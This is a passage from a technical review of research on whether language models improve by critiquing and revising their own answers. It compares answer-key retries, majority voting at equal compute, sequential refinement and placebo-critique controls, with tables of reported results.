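When a model retries only the questions it got wrong, it cannot turn a correct answer into a wrong one, so its score can only rise or stay the same.

*Self-Reflection in LLM Agents* (Renze and Guven, 2024) used this design with nine models and 1,000 multiple-choice questions. After each wrong answer, the model received the correct answer and wrote a reflection on its mistake. A program then deleted the answer labels and answer texts from the reflection, and the model tried again with some part of the edited reflection in the prompt. In a plain retry condition, the model was told only that its answer was wrong.

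GPT-4 scored 78.6 percent at first. It reached 82.7 percent with the plain retry, 84.0 with general advice, 87.6 with an explanation of the error and 92.5 with a worked solution. Renze and Guven report that all the gains were significant at p < 0.001. However, they used McNemar's test, which compares the number of wrong answers corrected with the number of right answers made wrong, and here no right answer could become wrong. By the calculation behind their figures, 13 corrected answers in 1,000 questions would have reached that significance level, whatever the cause.

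The plain retry corrected 41 of GPT-4's 214 errors, or 19 percent. Across the nine models, the rate ran from 11 to 29 percent. Random guessing among four or five options would correct 20 to 25 percent, so the retries did about as well as guessing. Without the answer key to pick out the errors, GPT-4 would have had to reconsider all 1,000 answers, and changing just over 5 percent of its 786 correct answers to wrong ones would have cancelled the 41 corrections.

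The retry condition makes the other results more informative because it uses the same selection of questions, and the model is also told that its first answer was wrong. GPT-4 scored 9.8 points higher with a worked solution than with the retry alone, so the solution's content clearly mattered. But the model had written that solution while it could see the correct answer. Renze and Guven acknowledge that such reflections guide the model towards the answer even when the answer itself is deleted. General advice, which reveals less about the answer, added only 1.3 points. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 81.5 percent with all six kinds of reflection together and 81.3 percent with the plain retry.

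Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025), in *Illusions of reflection*, adapted the design to an open-ended task and newer models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Eight models wrote questions for the Cognitive Reflection Test, a psychological test whose questions have an obvious but wrong answer. In the best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Most people think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In each of 64 sessions, a model had to write four new questions without copying any from the published tests. Three language models judged the questions, and a question failed if any judge objected to it.

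The models then retried only the failed items, and the earlier passes stayed in the score. The average pass rate rose from 0.230 to 0.441. A rise of that size is statistically significant in 64 sessions, but since no session's score could fall, the test is again little evidence of what caused it. The judging may also have contributed, because the judges agreed only moderately with human graders (a kappa of 0.54, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so some items probably failed or passed by luck.

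Among 120 initial failures with a recorded category, 80.8 percent led to the same fault on the retry. A few faults account for many of the failures, so two failures will often match by coincidence. Weatherhead and colleagues checked this on the 567 retries that failed again. Of these, 85.4 percent repeated the original fault, compared with 74.7 percent when they shuffled the categories. If the models had understood their faults, they should have repeated them less often than chance. The excess doesn't prove that reflection entrenched the errors, because the shuffling mixed different models together, and a model prone to a fault such as copying will repeat it with or without a reflection.

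In one example of a failed reflection, o4-mini proposed a well-known riddle about lily pads that double in area every day, wrongly reasoning that it was not part of the test. On the second attempt, the model gave the same justification and submitted the same riddle.

The experiment also included a plain retry, in which the model simply replaced its failed items. This did about as well as two of the reflective strategies, listing keywords for the errors and writing step-by-step instructions. Explaining the failure did better by roughly one item on average, but the difference was significant in only two of the eight models. Weatherhead and colleagues conclude that the gains come largely from having a second attempt. The results for keywords and instructions fit this conclusion well, but the content of the explanations may have had a small effect. The five models marketed for their reasoning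 gained no more than the other three.

When Igitkhanian and Arakelyan told small models only that their answers were wrong, the models improved more on questions with fixed options than on arithmetic. The average gain was 3.7 points on the three sets with fixed options and 0.9 points on the two arithmetic sets. An obvious explanation is that the models could rule out the option they had already chosen, though they seem to have done this poorly. On the yes-or-no questions about sport, the gains ranged from 0.6 to 11 points, so unless the models made very few errors at first, they often failed to switch to the only other answer.

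Experimenters still use the answer key in this way. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) includes a test in which the model is told that its answer is wrong but not where the error is. The test is meant to measure correction separately from error detection, which is a reasonable use of a key. But the baseline is a majority vote over ten samples, which gets no help from the key. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, one version of the correction method scored 61 percent on GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, while the vote scored 31 percent. On three sets of competition mathematics, the same version was at most 5 points ahead of the vote, and on one set it was a point behind. The larger lead on GPQA could come partly from eliminating options known to be wrong, although the lead was only 2 points on MathQA, which is also multiple choice.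 A fairer baseline would redraw answers until one matched the key, with the same limit on attempts as the correction method.

### Revising every answer

In *Self-Correcting Large Language Models*, Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues (2025) had six models review all their answers, right or wrong, over five rounds without an answer key. Each model got the same questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. The questions came from DisambiguationQA, which asks what a pronoun refers to, and TinyTruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions. With the simplest prompt, the accuracies averaged over the six models were as follows:

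| Test set and format | First answer | After one review | After five reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| DisambiguationQA, open-ended | 21.3 | 22.2 | 21.7 |
| DisambiguationQA, multiple choice | 36.5 | 35.3 | 38.2 |
| TinyTruthfulQA, open-ended | 73.3 | 71.6 | 72.6 |
| TinyTruthfulQA, multiple choice | 57.5 | 59.5 | 61.9 |

Rahmani and colleagues describe rapid early gains for open-ended answers, but these averages rise by one point on one set and fall by nearly two on the other. The clearest gain is 4.4 points, on the multiple-choice version of TinyTruthfulQA. Individual models' scores changed more. Qwen2.5-3B fell from 81 to 68 percent on the open-ended version of that set, and retrying only the wrong answers would have hidden this loss.

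Average accuracy can stay flat even when many individual answers change. Open-ended answers often changed from right to wrong or wrong to right, while multiple-choice answers mostly stayed the same. Rahmani and colleagues attribute this to the fixed options, which keep a model from drifting off the question but also make it hard to leave a wrong first choice. Fixed options don't always keep answers stable, since GPT-3.5 abandoned many right answers on CommonSenseQA. The prompts probably explain some of the difference between these results, because Rahmani and colleagues asked the models to review their previous responses without telling them to find problems. Grading may also explain some of the changes in open-ended answers, because language models marked them and could have judged two similar answers differently.

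### When a stop signal exists in practice

A gain measured with the answer key is still useful if something can recognise right answers in normal use. The ALFWorld results show that a loop with a reliable stop signal can work very well. But for most questions people ask a model, nobody has the key, so scores obtained with it don't carry over.

Reflexion's programming experiments show how reliable the signal has to be. The model wrote its own tests, revised its program when they failed and stopped when they passed. GPT-4 improved from 80.1 to 91.0 percent on HumanEval but fell from 80.1 to 77.1 percent on MBPP, a similar Python set. Of the programs that passed the model's tests, 1.4 percent were wrong on HumanEval and 16.3 percent on MBPP. Shinn and colleagues blame these false passes for the poor result on MBPP. But false passes only leave errors in place, and a score can fall below its starting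 point only if the model breaks programs that were right. On MBPP, 59 percent of the programs that failed the model's tests were correct, compared with 40 percent on HumanEval, which gave the model more correct programs to break.

Shinn and colleagues also removed parts of the loop on 50 hard Rust programming problems. GPT-4 alone solved 60 percent. With reflections but no tests it solved 52 percent, because it had no signal to stop and kept editing programs that already worked. With tests but no reflections it stayed at 60 percent, and with both it reached 68 percent. This suggests that the loop needed both reflections and tests, but the gain over GPT-4 alone is only four problems. Even if the full loop had repaired four programs and damaged none, a split that uneven would occur by chance one time in eight.

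A developer with a good set of tests can accept the gain from such a loop as real, but would need to compare the loop with resampling that uses the same amount of compute to know whether the reflections are worth having.

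## Self-critique against repeated sampling at equal cost

Answering a question and then running three rounds of critique and revision takes seven model calls. The comparison is with a vote among seven independent answers (self-consistency), which also takes seven calls. Neither method needs outside feedback, so the comparison shows which produces better answers from the model alone.

### What to count

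Calls are the easiest thing to count. Wang, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning in Token Economies*, treat their number as a rough proxy for cost, useful because an experimenter can fix it in advance. But one call may produce a one-word verdict and another a page of reasoning, so tokens are a more exact measure. Commercial providers charge for the tokens a model reads as well as those it writes:

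price = input rate × tokens read + output rate × tokens written

Reading adds more tokens to a critique loop than to a vote, because later calls have to reread the earlier answer and its critique. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) counted only the tokens that models wrote, including critiques and reflections hidden from the user. Leaving out the tokens they read favours the loops. When Mirzaei's models picked the best of their own eight answers, they read 1.25 to 1.42 tokens for every token they wrote, compared with 0.22 to 0.37 for voting. Counting both kinds of token widened voting's largest lead over this method from 14.1 to 16.8 points.

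Voting is also faster than self-critique if there is enough hardware, because independent samples can run at the same time, whereas a revision can't start until the critique is complete.

### A curve from one pool of answers

Voting works with any number of samples, so its accuracy can be plotted as a curve against tokens used. Mirzaei drew 16 answers to each question and built the whole curve from them. To estimate the accuracy of a vote among six, a program picks six of the 16 at random, finds their most common answer, and records whether that answer is right and how many tokens the six contain. It does this 200 times and averages the results. Drawing fresh samples for each of the eight points on the curve would have required 52 answers per question. The estimate is least reliable for a vote among all 16, because there is only one way to choose them and the estimate therefore comes from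 a single run.

Mirzaei then measured how many tokens each method used and compared its accuracy with the repeated-sampling curve at the same token count. On GSM8K, one sample from Qwen2.5-1.5B, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters, used 297 tokens on average and was right 70.1 percent of the time. A vote among 16 samples used 4,749 tokens and was right 80.9 percent of the time. Three rounds of Self-Refine, the critique loop of Madaan and colleagues, used 1,784 tokens, about as many as six samples. Self-Refine was right 72.0 percent of the time, 6.3 points below the curve's 78.3 percent at that token count.

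Wang and colleagues explain the shape of such curves with a simple model. If a question has two possible answers and a language model picks the right one 60 percent of the time, a vote among 15 samples will be right 79 percent of the time. If it does so only 40 percent of the time, the vote will be right 21 percent of the time. Voting therefore helps on questions the language model usually gets right and hurts on those where it favours a wrong answer. A vote between two samples does no better than one sample, because the two answers either agree or tie.

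### Comparisons before 2026

Wang and colleagues tested seven strategies, mostly with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 versions from 2023, on 100 questions from each of five test sets. In their main comparison, each strategy could use up to 20 calls or 10,000 tokens per question. One strategy was multi-agent debate, in which copies of a model revise their answers after reading each other's. Voting beat both debate and Reflexion on four sets and did as well on the fifth.

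Reflexion seems to have trailed voting largely because GPT-4 missed most of its own wrong answers and so did not retry them. When GPT-4 judged its own GSM8K answers, it accepted 99.2 percent of the right ones but recognised only 15.6 percent of the wrong ones. On HotpotQA, it recognised only 2.9 percent of the wrong ones. When the answer key replaced GPT-4 as the judge, Reflexion beat voting by a wide margin.

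One method, Tree of Thoughts, did beat voting at equal cost. It has a model propose partial solutions, evaluate them and drop the unpromising ones. Wang and colleagues tried it on the Game of 24, in which the player must make 24 from four numbers. GPT-4 did far better with it than with voting, while GPT-3.5 did worse. When the researchers dropped partial solutions at random instead, GPT-4's results fell steeply, so its evaluations must have been informative. The puzzle suits the method because judging whether the remaining numbers can still make 24 is easier than finding the full solution.

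Li, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Generate a Better Answer by Aggregating Their Own Responses*, allowed each method four calls. With Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o mini, Self-Refine scored 0.4 to 5.3 points below voting in all ten comparisons where both methods applied. They also had the model sample three answers, then use the fourth call to write a new one with all three in view and no request to criticise them. This did about as well as voting on mathematics and knowledge questions.

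Combining answers in this way also works for open-ended requests, where majority voting isn't possible. On AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's reply to one from GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o mini scored 48.0 percent with a single reply, 51.6 with Self-Refine and 55.9 with the combined reply. Llama 3 8B scored 27.6, 24.4 and 29.3 percent. Self-Refine helped the stronger model here, but combining replies helped it more, with the same number of calls and no critique.

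### Mirzaei's 36 comparisons

Mirzaei objected that the 2024 study used 100 questions per set and reported no confidence intervals, so most of its differences could not be distinguished from chance. The new experiment used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters and 150 questions each from GSM8K and MATH-500, a set of competition problems. No method had access to the correct answers. The experiment compared seven methods on the two smaller models and four on the largest with the sampling curve, for a total of 36 comparisons.

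No method was significantly better than voting at the same cost, and in ten comparisons the method was significantly worse. All ten involved a model inspecting its own output. The table gives the difference from voting in percentage points, with an asterisk for significant results. "Forced Reflexion" always reflects and retries three times, and "pick of eight" means the model chooses the best of its own eight answers.

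| Model and test set | Self-Refine | Forced Reflexion | Pick of eight | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | −6.3 | −5.0 | −7.7* | −5.2 |
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | −6.3 | −9.0* | −8.1* | −5.6 |
| 3B, GSM8K | −4.7* | −5.3* | −4.9 | −2.3 |
| 3B, MATH-500 | −5.1 | −4.2 | −14.1* | −2.4 |
| 7B, GSM8K | −3.6* | −5.5* | −2.6 | not run |
| 7B, MATH-500 | −6.3* | −10.1* | −2.4 | not run |

The asterisks mark differences that are significant after correcting for the number of methods tested on each model and test set. When Mirzaei corrected for all 36 comparisons, only the two largest deficits remained significant (−14.1 and −10.1). The case against self-inspection therefore rests more on the consistency of the results than on any single one, since all 18 comparisons in the first three columns are negative.

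Mirzaei formed that group of three methods after seeing results, so 18 out of 18 is weaker evidence than it appears. The group fixed in advance included debate instead of the pick of eight, and its 16 comparisons were all negative too. These comparisons are not independent, since methods share a sampling curve and all three models answered the same questions. Counting each pairing of model and test set once gives six negative results out of six, which would happen by chance about one time in 64.

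In five of the six rows, Self-Refine's accuracy was identical to that of a single ordinary answer, and in the sixth it was 2.6 points lower. Three rounds of critique and rewriting barely changed accuracy, while a vote using the same number of tokens gained several points. We can't tell from these totals whether the critiques left nearly every answer alone or fixed about as many as they spoiled.

In its original form, Reflexion has the model judge its own answer and retry only if it judges the answer wrong. Qwen2.5-1.5B judged all 300 of its answers correct, although 120 were scored as wrong, so it never retried. Mirzaei had therefore measured a single answer followed by a short verdict. On GSM8K this scored 3.9 points above the curve, the best result of any method relative to it. Without a log of the retries, that result would have looked like mild evidence for reflection. Qwen2.5-3B retried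 on 23 percent of GSM8K questions and 69 percent of MATH-500 questions. The forced version tests the retry mechanism in cases where the model would otherwise judge its answer correct and not retry.

The result for MATH-500 depends partly on how the experiment treated unfinished answers. Each call was limited to 1,024 tokens, which cut off some solutions before the final answer. Voting needs only some of its samples to finish, whereas a method with a single answer scores nothing if that answer is cut off. Mirzaei repeated the analysis on questions where every method gave a readable answer. Two methods then scored significantly higher than voting: asking the 3B model to plan before solving (by 8.5 points) and the pick of eight at 7B (by 2.7 points). These subsets leave out about 30 percent of the questions, mostly long and hard ones, so they don't overturn the main analysis, but they weaken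 the claim that nothing beats voting.

All of this evidence comes from small models solving mathematics problems. Larger models may criticise themselves better, and there is more to critique in an essay than in a single number. Voting, the rival method, also works best in mathematics.

### Choosing an answer and counting votes

The pick of eight allows a stricter test, because a program can take a vote among the same eight answers. The two methods then share the model, the samples and almost all the tokens, and differ only in the last step. The first column shows the accuracy of a single sample from Mirzaei's pool.

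| Model and test set | One sample | Model's pick of eight | Vote among the same eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 70.1 | 71.3 | 79.3 |
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 44.1 | 46.7 | 58.0 |
| 3B, GSM8K | 84.4 | 84.0 | 89.3 |
| 3B, MATH-500 | 55.7 | 52.0 | 69.3 |
| 7B, GSM8K | 90.1 | 90.7 | 92.7 |
| 7B, MATH-500 | 67.9 | 71.3 | 72.7 |

The vote won by 5 to 17 points on the two smaller models. At 7B its lead was 1 to 2 points, which could be chance. On average the model's pick was about half a point better than one sample, so these models gained very little from being able to compare eight solutions. Their choice matched the most common answer on 63 to 95 percent of questions. Mirzaei argues from this that they were not choosing at random, but a random choice would also often match the most common answer, because more of the solutions give it. The 1.5B model chose the first solution on the list about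 three quarters of the time.

As the models grew, their picks differed from the vote less often, on 30, 17 and 8 of the 150 GSM8K questions. When only one of the two was right, it was the model's pick in 12.5, 21.4 and 20.0 percent of cases. Mirzaei concludes that the gap closes because the picks increasingly agree with the vote, not because they become more accurate than it. Eight disagreements at 7B are too few to project this result onto much larger models. Mirzaei also points to a 2025 study in which a 7B model trained to verify its answers beat voting, so the lack of such training may be the problem.

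### Debate

Multi-agent debate usually ends in a vote, and most of its benefit seems to come from that vote. In the experiments of Wang and colleagues, six agents first answered independently, so the first six calls were the same as six samples for a vote. In later rounds, the agents read each other's answers and gave less varied answers themselves, and accuracy rose more slowly than with further independent samples.

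Mirzaei's debates, with three agents and two rounds, scored 2 to 3.4 points above a single answer but 2.3 to 5.6 points below voting with the same compute. *Debate or Vote* (Choi et al., 2025), which Mirzaei also cites, found that majority voting accounts for most of the measured benefit of debate. The paper argues that agents' belief in the right answer follows a martingale, a process whose expected next value equals its present one. Under that model, a round of discussion may move a particular group towards or away from the right answer, but the average change is zero.

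### Why losing to a vote does not make a critique useless

Debate improved on a single answer but still did worse than voting, and the same can happen with a critique. Suppose a model gets 60 percent right at first, 62 percent after a placebo critique and 67 percent after a real one, while a vote using the same number of tokens gets 70 percent. The content effect is 5 points over the placebo, but the critique still scores 3 points below the vote. If the placebo also led to 67 percent, the content effect would be zero, and the critique would still score 3 points below the vote. We therefore can't use the comparison with voting to determine whether the critique's content helped.

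If a self-critique loop does worse than voting with the same compute, the loop is a poor use of compute wherever voting is possible. Better results than voting would justify using the loop but would not show that the critique's content caused the improvement.

### Refining before the vote

A critique loop and a vote can also work together. In *Refining Over Resampling*, four open models generated eight answers to each mathematics problem, revised each answer over four rounds and then voted. Averaged over five test sets, voting after revision beat voting among eight unrevised answers by 4.5 to 12.5 points.

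Refinement takes far more computation than plain voting. Each round has three steps, in which the model continues or rewrites its reasoning, criticises it and corrects it. That makes 8 + 8 × 4 × 3 = 104 calls, compared with 8 for the plain vote. The paper's comparison table lists the additional computation over each baseline. Assuming that eight samples take eight times as much computation as one ordinary answer, a rough estimate from the table is that refinement used about 6 times as much computation as voting with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 21 to 23 times as much with the two 8-billion-parameter models and 34 times as much with Qwen2.5-1.5B. The paper states that it does not scale voting up to the same compute.

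More votes might not have closed the gap. When the experimenters grouped sampled solutions to AIME 2024 problems by similarity, 2 samples formed about 1.2 groups and 32 samples formed only about 2.5. Once the most common answer is stable, further samples hardly change the vote. A critique loop could therefore have an advantage at large budgets, but testing this would require a vote among about 100 answers.

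Several of the test sets are tiny. AIME, a US mathematics competition, has 30 problems and the AMC set has 40, so one problem is worth 3.3 percentage points on AIME and 2.5 on AMC. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's rise from 6.7 to 16.7 percent on AIME 2025 is a gain of three problems. With eight samples, Ministral-8B scored 45.0 percent on AMC after two rounds, 35.0 after three and 42.5 after four, which gives an idea of how noisy the scores are.

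The largest gain, Qwen2.5-1.5B's rise from 29.4 to 58.0 percent on the 500 problems of MATH500, is too big to be noise. *Refining Over Resampling* seems to have used the version without instruction tuning, since its single-answer score was only 26.2 percent, while the instruction-tuned version scored 47.3 percent on Mirzaei's sample of the same problems. A model without instruction tuning may often fail to state its answer in the form the grader expects, in which case part of the gain could be format repair.

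The paper's test without the critic helps to divide up the gains. In that condition the model still rewrote and corrected its answers, but it wrote no critique. These are averages over the five test sets, with the number of calls that each procedure implies:

| Procedure | Calls | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote among eight answers | 8 | 39.0 | 13.2 |
| Rewriting without critiques, then vote | 72 | 42.7 | 21.9 |
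| Rewriting with critiques, then vote | 104 | 44.6 | 25.7 |

About two thirds of the gain appeared without any critique. In this experiment, the critiques' content can explain at most the remaining 2 to 4 points, and some of those may come from the extra text.

In one of the paper's examples, a critique prompts a rewrite without identifying the real error. The model's first solution reached the correct angle, 28 degrees, by faulty reasoning. The critique faulted the solution for ignoring a right angle, which the problem does not contain, and proposed an equation that would make the answer negative. The model then wrote a new derivation that also reached 28 degrees but treated the wrong pair of angles in an isosceles triangle as equal. The paper presents this as a successful correction, although both the critique's diagnosis and the new argument were wrong.

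### One chain of revisions or many separate attempts

Researchers who study how best to use computing power call a chain of revisions sequential sampling and a set of independent attempts parallel sampling. Their results conflict, partly because they hold different things equal when comparing the two.

Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, compared the two methods using the same number of solutions for each. Parallel sampling did better in tests of Qwen3, distilled DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 models on AIME 2025 and programming problems. Taking a vote among the answers in a sequential chain did not close the gap, nor did choosing a right answer whenever the chain contained one. Prompt length did not explain the gap either, since adding up to 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code left accuracy unchanged.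 But solutions in a chain were less varied than independent ones. Qwen3-14B, for example, repeated almost the same faulty argument, with the same wrong answer, in its seventh and eighth attempts at one problem.

These chains also used fewer tokens than the same number of parallel samples, because models thought less in later rounds, in some cases for under 2,000 tokens. Comparing two versions of the second prompt gives better evidence about self-critique. On AIME, "Please re-answer" worked better than asking the model to find and fix problems in its previous response. With Qwen3 models, asking for problems lowered accuracy as the chain went on. On programming problems, the two prompts did about equally well.

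Sharma and Chopra (2025), in *The Sequential Edge*, report the opposite result at what they call matched compute. They gave five open models three, six or nine steps, either as a chain or as separate attempts, and the chain scored higher in 43 of 45 comparisons. Qwen3-235B scored 76.7 percent on AIME 2025 with a chain of six steps and 30.0 percent with a vote among six separate attempts.

The comparison matched token limits, with up to 4,096 tokens allowed for each step or attempt. This may have put the parallel arm at a disadvantage. A solution to a hard competition problem can easily exceed 4,096 tokens, and an independent attempt cut off at the limit contributes no answer. In the chain, the next prompt began "Wait, continue your analysis", so the model could finish an incomplete solution. The results fit this explanation, since the chain's lead averaged about 19 points on AIME, where solutions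 are long, and 4.5 points on the multiple-choice questions of GPQA. The smaller lead on GPQA is still evidence in favour of chains. When Sharma and Chopra varied one model's budget on GPQA from 2,000 to 16,000 tokens, the chain stayed 6.6 to 8.9 points ahead.

*Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence for sequential refinement. The study tested a 36-billion-parameter model from ByteDance on 456 hard programming problems. In the refinement method, the model wrote a program, then judged it eight times without running it. If all eight verdicts were favourable, it stopped. Otherwise it used one unfavourable verdict to revise the program. In the parallel method, the model wrote separate programs and submitted the one with the largest number of favourable verdicts. At 160,000 tokens per problem, refinement solved about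 49 percent and parallel sampling about 45 percent. Refinement levelled off at about 55 percent with 500,000 tokens, and 16 parallel chains of refinement reached 61 percent with 7.6 million.

This comparison did use equal numbers of tokens, and the test set was large enough to make the result meaningful. But the researchers had trained this model to judge and repair programs, with rewards based on whether the code worked, while Mirzaei's models had no such training. The parallel sampling method also differed, because programs have no short final answer to vote on. It relied instead on the model's verdicts, which were imperfect. In a separate test of an early version, choosing by these verdicts gave a working program for about 48 percent of problems, although at least one of eight attempts worked for about 54 percent.

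Refinement may also have led because the refining model stopped early on problems it judged solved, which left more of the average budget for hard ones. The parallel arm wrote the same number of programs for every problem. Zhang and colleagues attribute the lead to the diagnostic feedback in the verdicts, and they may be right. To confirm this, they would need a third arm that discards each rejected program and writes a new one from scratch, using the same eight verdicts to determine when to stop.

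Model strength may matter even without special training. *Multi-Dimensional Reference-Free Refinement for Autoformalization* (2026) compares repeated refinement with independent sampling for translating mathematics into a formal language. Independent sampling worked better for two specialised models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, while refinement worked better for GPT-5.4. The experiment used a judge to score the translations, so it doesn't show what GPT-5.4 can do alone.

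### Olympiad proofs

Some leading systems for mathematical proof use self-critique. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025), by Huang and Yang, describes a loop in which models check and revise their own proofs. According to *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), the loop reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad with models publicly available at the time. Aletheia, a research agent built on Google's Gemini Deep Think, likewise divides the work among a generator, a verifier and a reviser, and has progressed from olympiad problems to research mathematics.

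These successes show that such loops can produce excellent proofs. They don't show whether the loops use a budget better than repeated sampling, and an olympiad has only six problems on which to test that. Refinement may not always be necessary. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* reports that Nomos achieved top results on the Putnam, a university competition, by generating proofs in parallel, scoring them and consolidating the results, with no revision in response to feedback. But Nomos uses a different model and was tested on a different competition, so its success can't settle the question either.

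*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) measures the effect of additional rounds within one system. A model trained to assess its own proofs made 32 separate attempts at each problem, and average proof quality rose substantially as the maximum number of rounds increased from one to eight. The paper explains that a single attempt often can't produce a complete and rigorous proof of a hard competition problem within its limit of 128,000 tokens. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the extra tokens in later rounds, which let the model finish proofs that would otherwise have stayed incomplete.

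Voting doesn't work for proofs, because two correct proofs rarely have the same text. The matching baseline is to write many proofs from scratch and submit the one that the same verifier rates highest. If both methods use the same model, verifier and number of tokens, a better score for the revised proofs would mean that revision helped more than further attempts.

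## Replacing the critique with a placebo

A comparison with voting can't show whether a critique's content matters. To test that, an experimenter has to run the second pass with the same question, first answer and revision prompt each time, changing only the text where the critique would go.

In the cyclist example, the prompt might contain only a request to improve the answer of 15 km/h. It might also include a general reminder to check every step, a critique written for another problem that mentions a missing unit, or the critique that explains why 15 is wrong. Each version in the table adds something to the one above it.

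| In place of the critique | What it adds | What can still leak |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Another pass with the first answer in view | The request may name the goal or imply that the answer is faulty |
| A fixed generic critique | Some text to respond to | General advice can help, "incorrect" is a verdict, and length and tone may differ from a real critique |
| A critique of another answer | The real critic's style, detail and typical length | Advice that suits many answers still applies, while misplaced advice can do harm |
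| The matched critique | Information about this answer | |

*Form, Not Content?* (2026) and İşcan apply the same idea to error reports from failed programs.

Asking for a revision without a critique is the easiest control to run, and it can reverse a conclusion. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), a model judge preferred answers revised with a user's feedback to unrevised answers, by 51.0 to 37.6 percent. It also preferred answers revised without the feedback to those revised with it, by 57.3 to 28.9 percent. The judge may have missed what the user wanted, but its preference for the revised answers over the unrevised ones was not evidence that the feedback had helped.

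Shuffled critiques are a stricter control, but they can make answers worse, because advice about another answer can lead a model to spoil a good passage. *LLMs are Superior Feedback Providers* (2024) reports such a case in lie detection. Shuffling the feedback among examples lowered performance significantly, while the text "No feedback." still left a slight improvement. Subtracting the shuffled result can therefore exaggerate the effect of the critique's content, so it is safer to compare the matched critique with whichever control did best.

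The wording of a critique can also affect the revision, even when the verdict stays the same. In *Feedback as an Interface*, Liu, Tomori and colleagues (2026) had seven open models revise translations after reading an evaluator's comments. Another model wrote a short and a long version of each comment, with instructions to keep the score, main issue and recommendation. Translations revised with the short version had an average quality score of 83.30, against 80.67 with the long version. Even a rewrite that stayed close to the original wording lowered the score by 1.87 points compared with the original comment. A placebo that differs from the real critique in detail or phrasing could therefore produce a gap of a point or two unrelated to whether the critique was right.

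The task also has to leave room for improvement. *Critique-Guided Distillation for Robust Reasoning via Refinement* (2025) trained models on relevant, irrelevant or generic critiques and found almost identical scores on GSM8K (85.5 to 85.7 percent). But the model had scored 85.3 percent before this training, so the test could hardly have distinguished good critiques from useless ones.

### Self-Refine's early comparison

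Madaan and colleagues ran a simple version of this test in 2023, comparing Self-Refine's specific feedback, such as "Avoid repeated calculations in the for loop", with generic feedback, such as "Improve the efficiency of the code", and with no feedback. The first column gives the scores before any revision.

| Task and model | First answer | No feedback | Generic feedback | Specific feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
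| Code optimisation, ChatGPT | 23.9 | 24.8 | 26.0 | 27.5 |
| Sentiment reversal, ChatGPT | 11.4 | 0 | 31.2 | 43.2 |
| Acronym generation, GPT-3.5 | 41.6 | 48.0 | 54.0 | 56.4 |

Specific feedback scored highest on all three tasks, but it beat generic feedback by only 1.5 points on code and 2.4 on acronyms. It led by 12 points on sentiment reversal, where the model rewrites a review to express the opposite opinion. Revisions made without feedback scored zero on that task, which suggests that they failed at the task itself. Perhaps the feedback also reminded the model which opinion the review was supposed to express.

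Differences between scores are easy to interpret only for the code task, where a score is the share of programs that the model sped up. The other two tasks use preference votes, so a score also depends on the text that the output was compared with. No condition used shuffled feedback, so part of the advantage of specific feedback could come from its length or level of detail.

### All four versions in one experiment

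Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, tested the full set of controls on WritingBench, a benchmark of writing tasks scored by a model. Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, averaged 72.33 on its first drafts. It then revised the same drafts under each condition, with the same revision prompt and settings. The results include all revisions, even those that made a draft worse.

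| Feedback on the draft | Score after revision | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.30 | 0.97 |
| Fixed generic critique | 73.34 | 1.01 |
| Trained critic's critique of another draft | 72.88 | 0.55 |
| Untrained larger critic's matched critique | 73.82 | 1.49 |
| Trained critic's matched critique | 75.11 | 2.78 |

The trained critic's matched critiques gained 1.77 points more than the best placebo, which is strong evidence of a content effect. The difference is unlikely to be noise, because repeat runs in the study's main WritingBench comparison varied by only about 0.1 points. General advice that the critic had picked up in training can't explain it, because the shuffled critiques contained the same kind of advice and did worse than no critique.

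But the critic was trained for this job. It began as a copy of Qwen3-8B and wrote four critiques of each training draft, and Qwen3-8B revised the draft once with each critique. A much larger model, gpt-oss-120B, then judged whether the critique identified a real weakness, whether the revision followed it, and whether that aspect of the draft improved, a judgement Kim and colleagues call TAISCORE. Training made high-scoring critiques more likely, so the critic learned from thousands of examples which critiques Qwen3-8B could use.

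Without such training, gpt-oss-120B gained only 1.49 points as a critic, about half a point more than the generic critique. Kim and colleagues did not shuffle its critiques, so we can't tell how much of that half point depended on matching each critique to its draft. The comparison also leaves out an untrained Qwen3-8B criticising its own draft, the case closest to intrinsic self-correction.

In a separate analysis using only untrained critics, Kim and colleagues replaced an 8-billion-parameter critic with one of 32 or 70 billion parameters. A judge rated the larger critics' critiques higher in all five comparisons, but the revisions improved by the equivalent of only 0.2 to 1.5 points on the scale above. In two comparisons, the reviser followed the larger critic's advice less closely. For a martial-arts story, the smaller critic suggested changes such as adding a former rival, and the reviser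 made them. The larger critic suggested redesigning the symbolism, motives, climax and dialogue together, and the reviser adopted only parts of this.

Replacing the reviser with a larger model while keeping the critique fixed raised the gain by 3 to 6 points. Kim and colleagues conclude that a critique's usefulness depends on which model carries it out. The larger revisers followed the critiques more closely, but they might also have improved the drafts more than smaller revisers without any critique, and this analysis had no no-critique control.

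### When self-critique does harm

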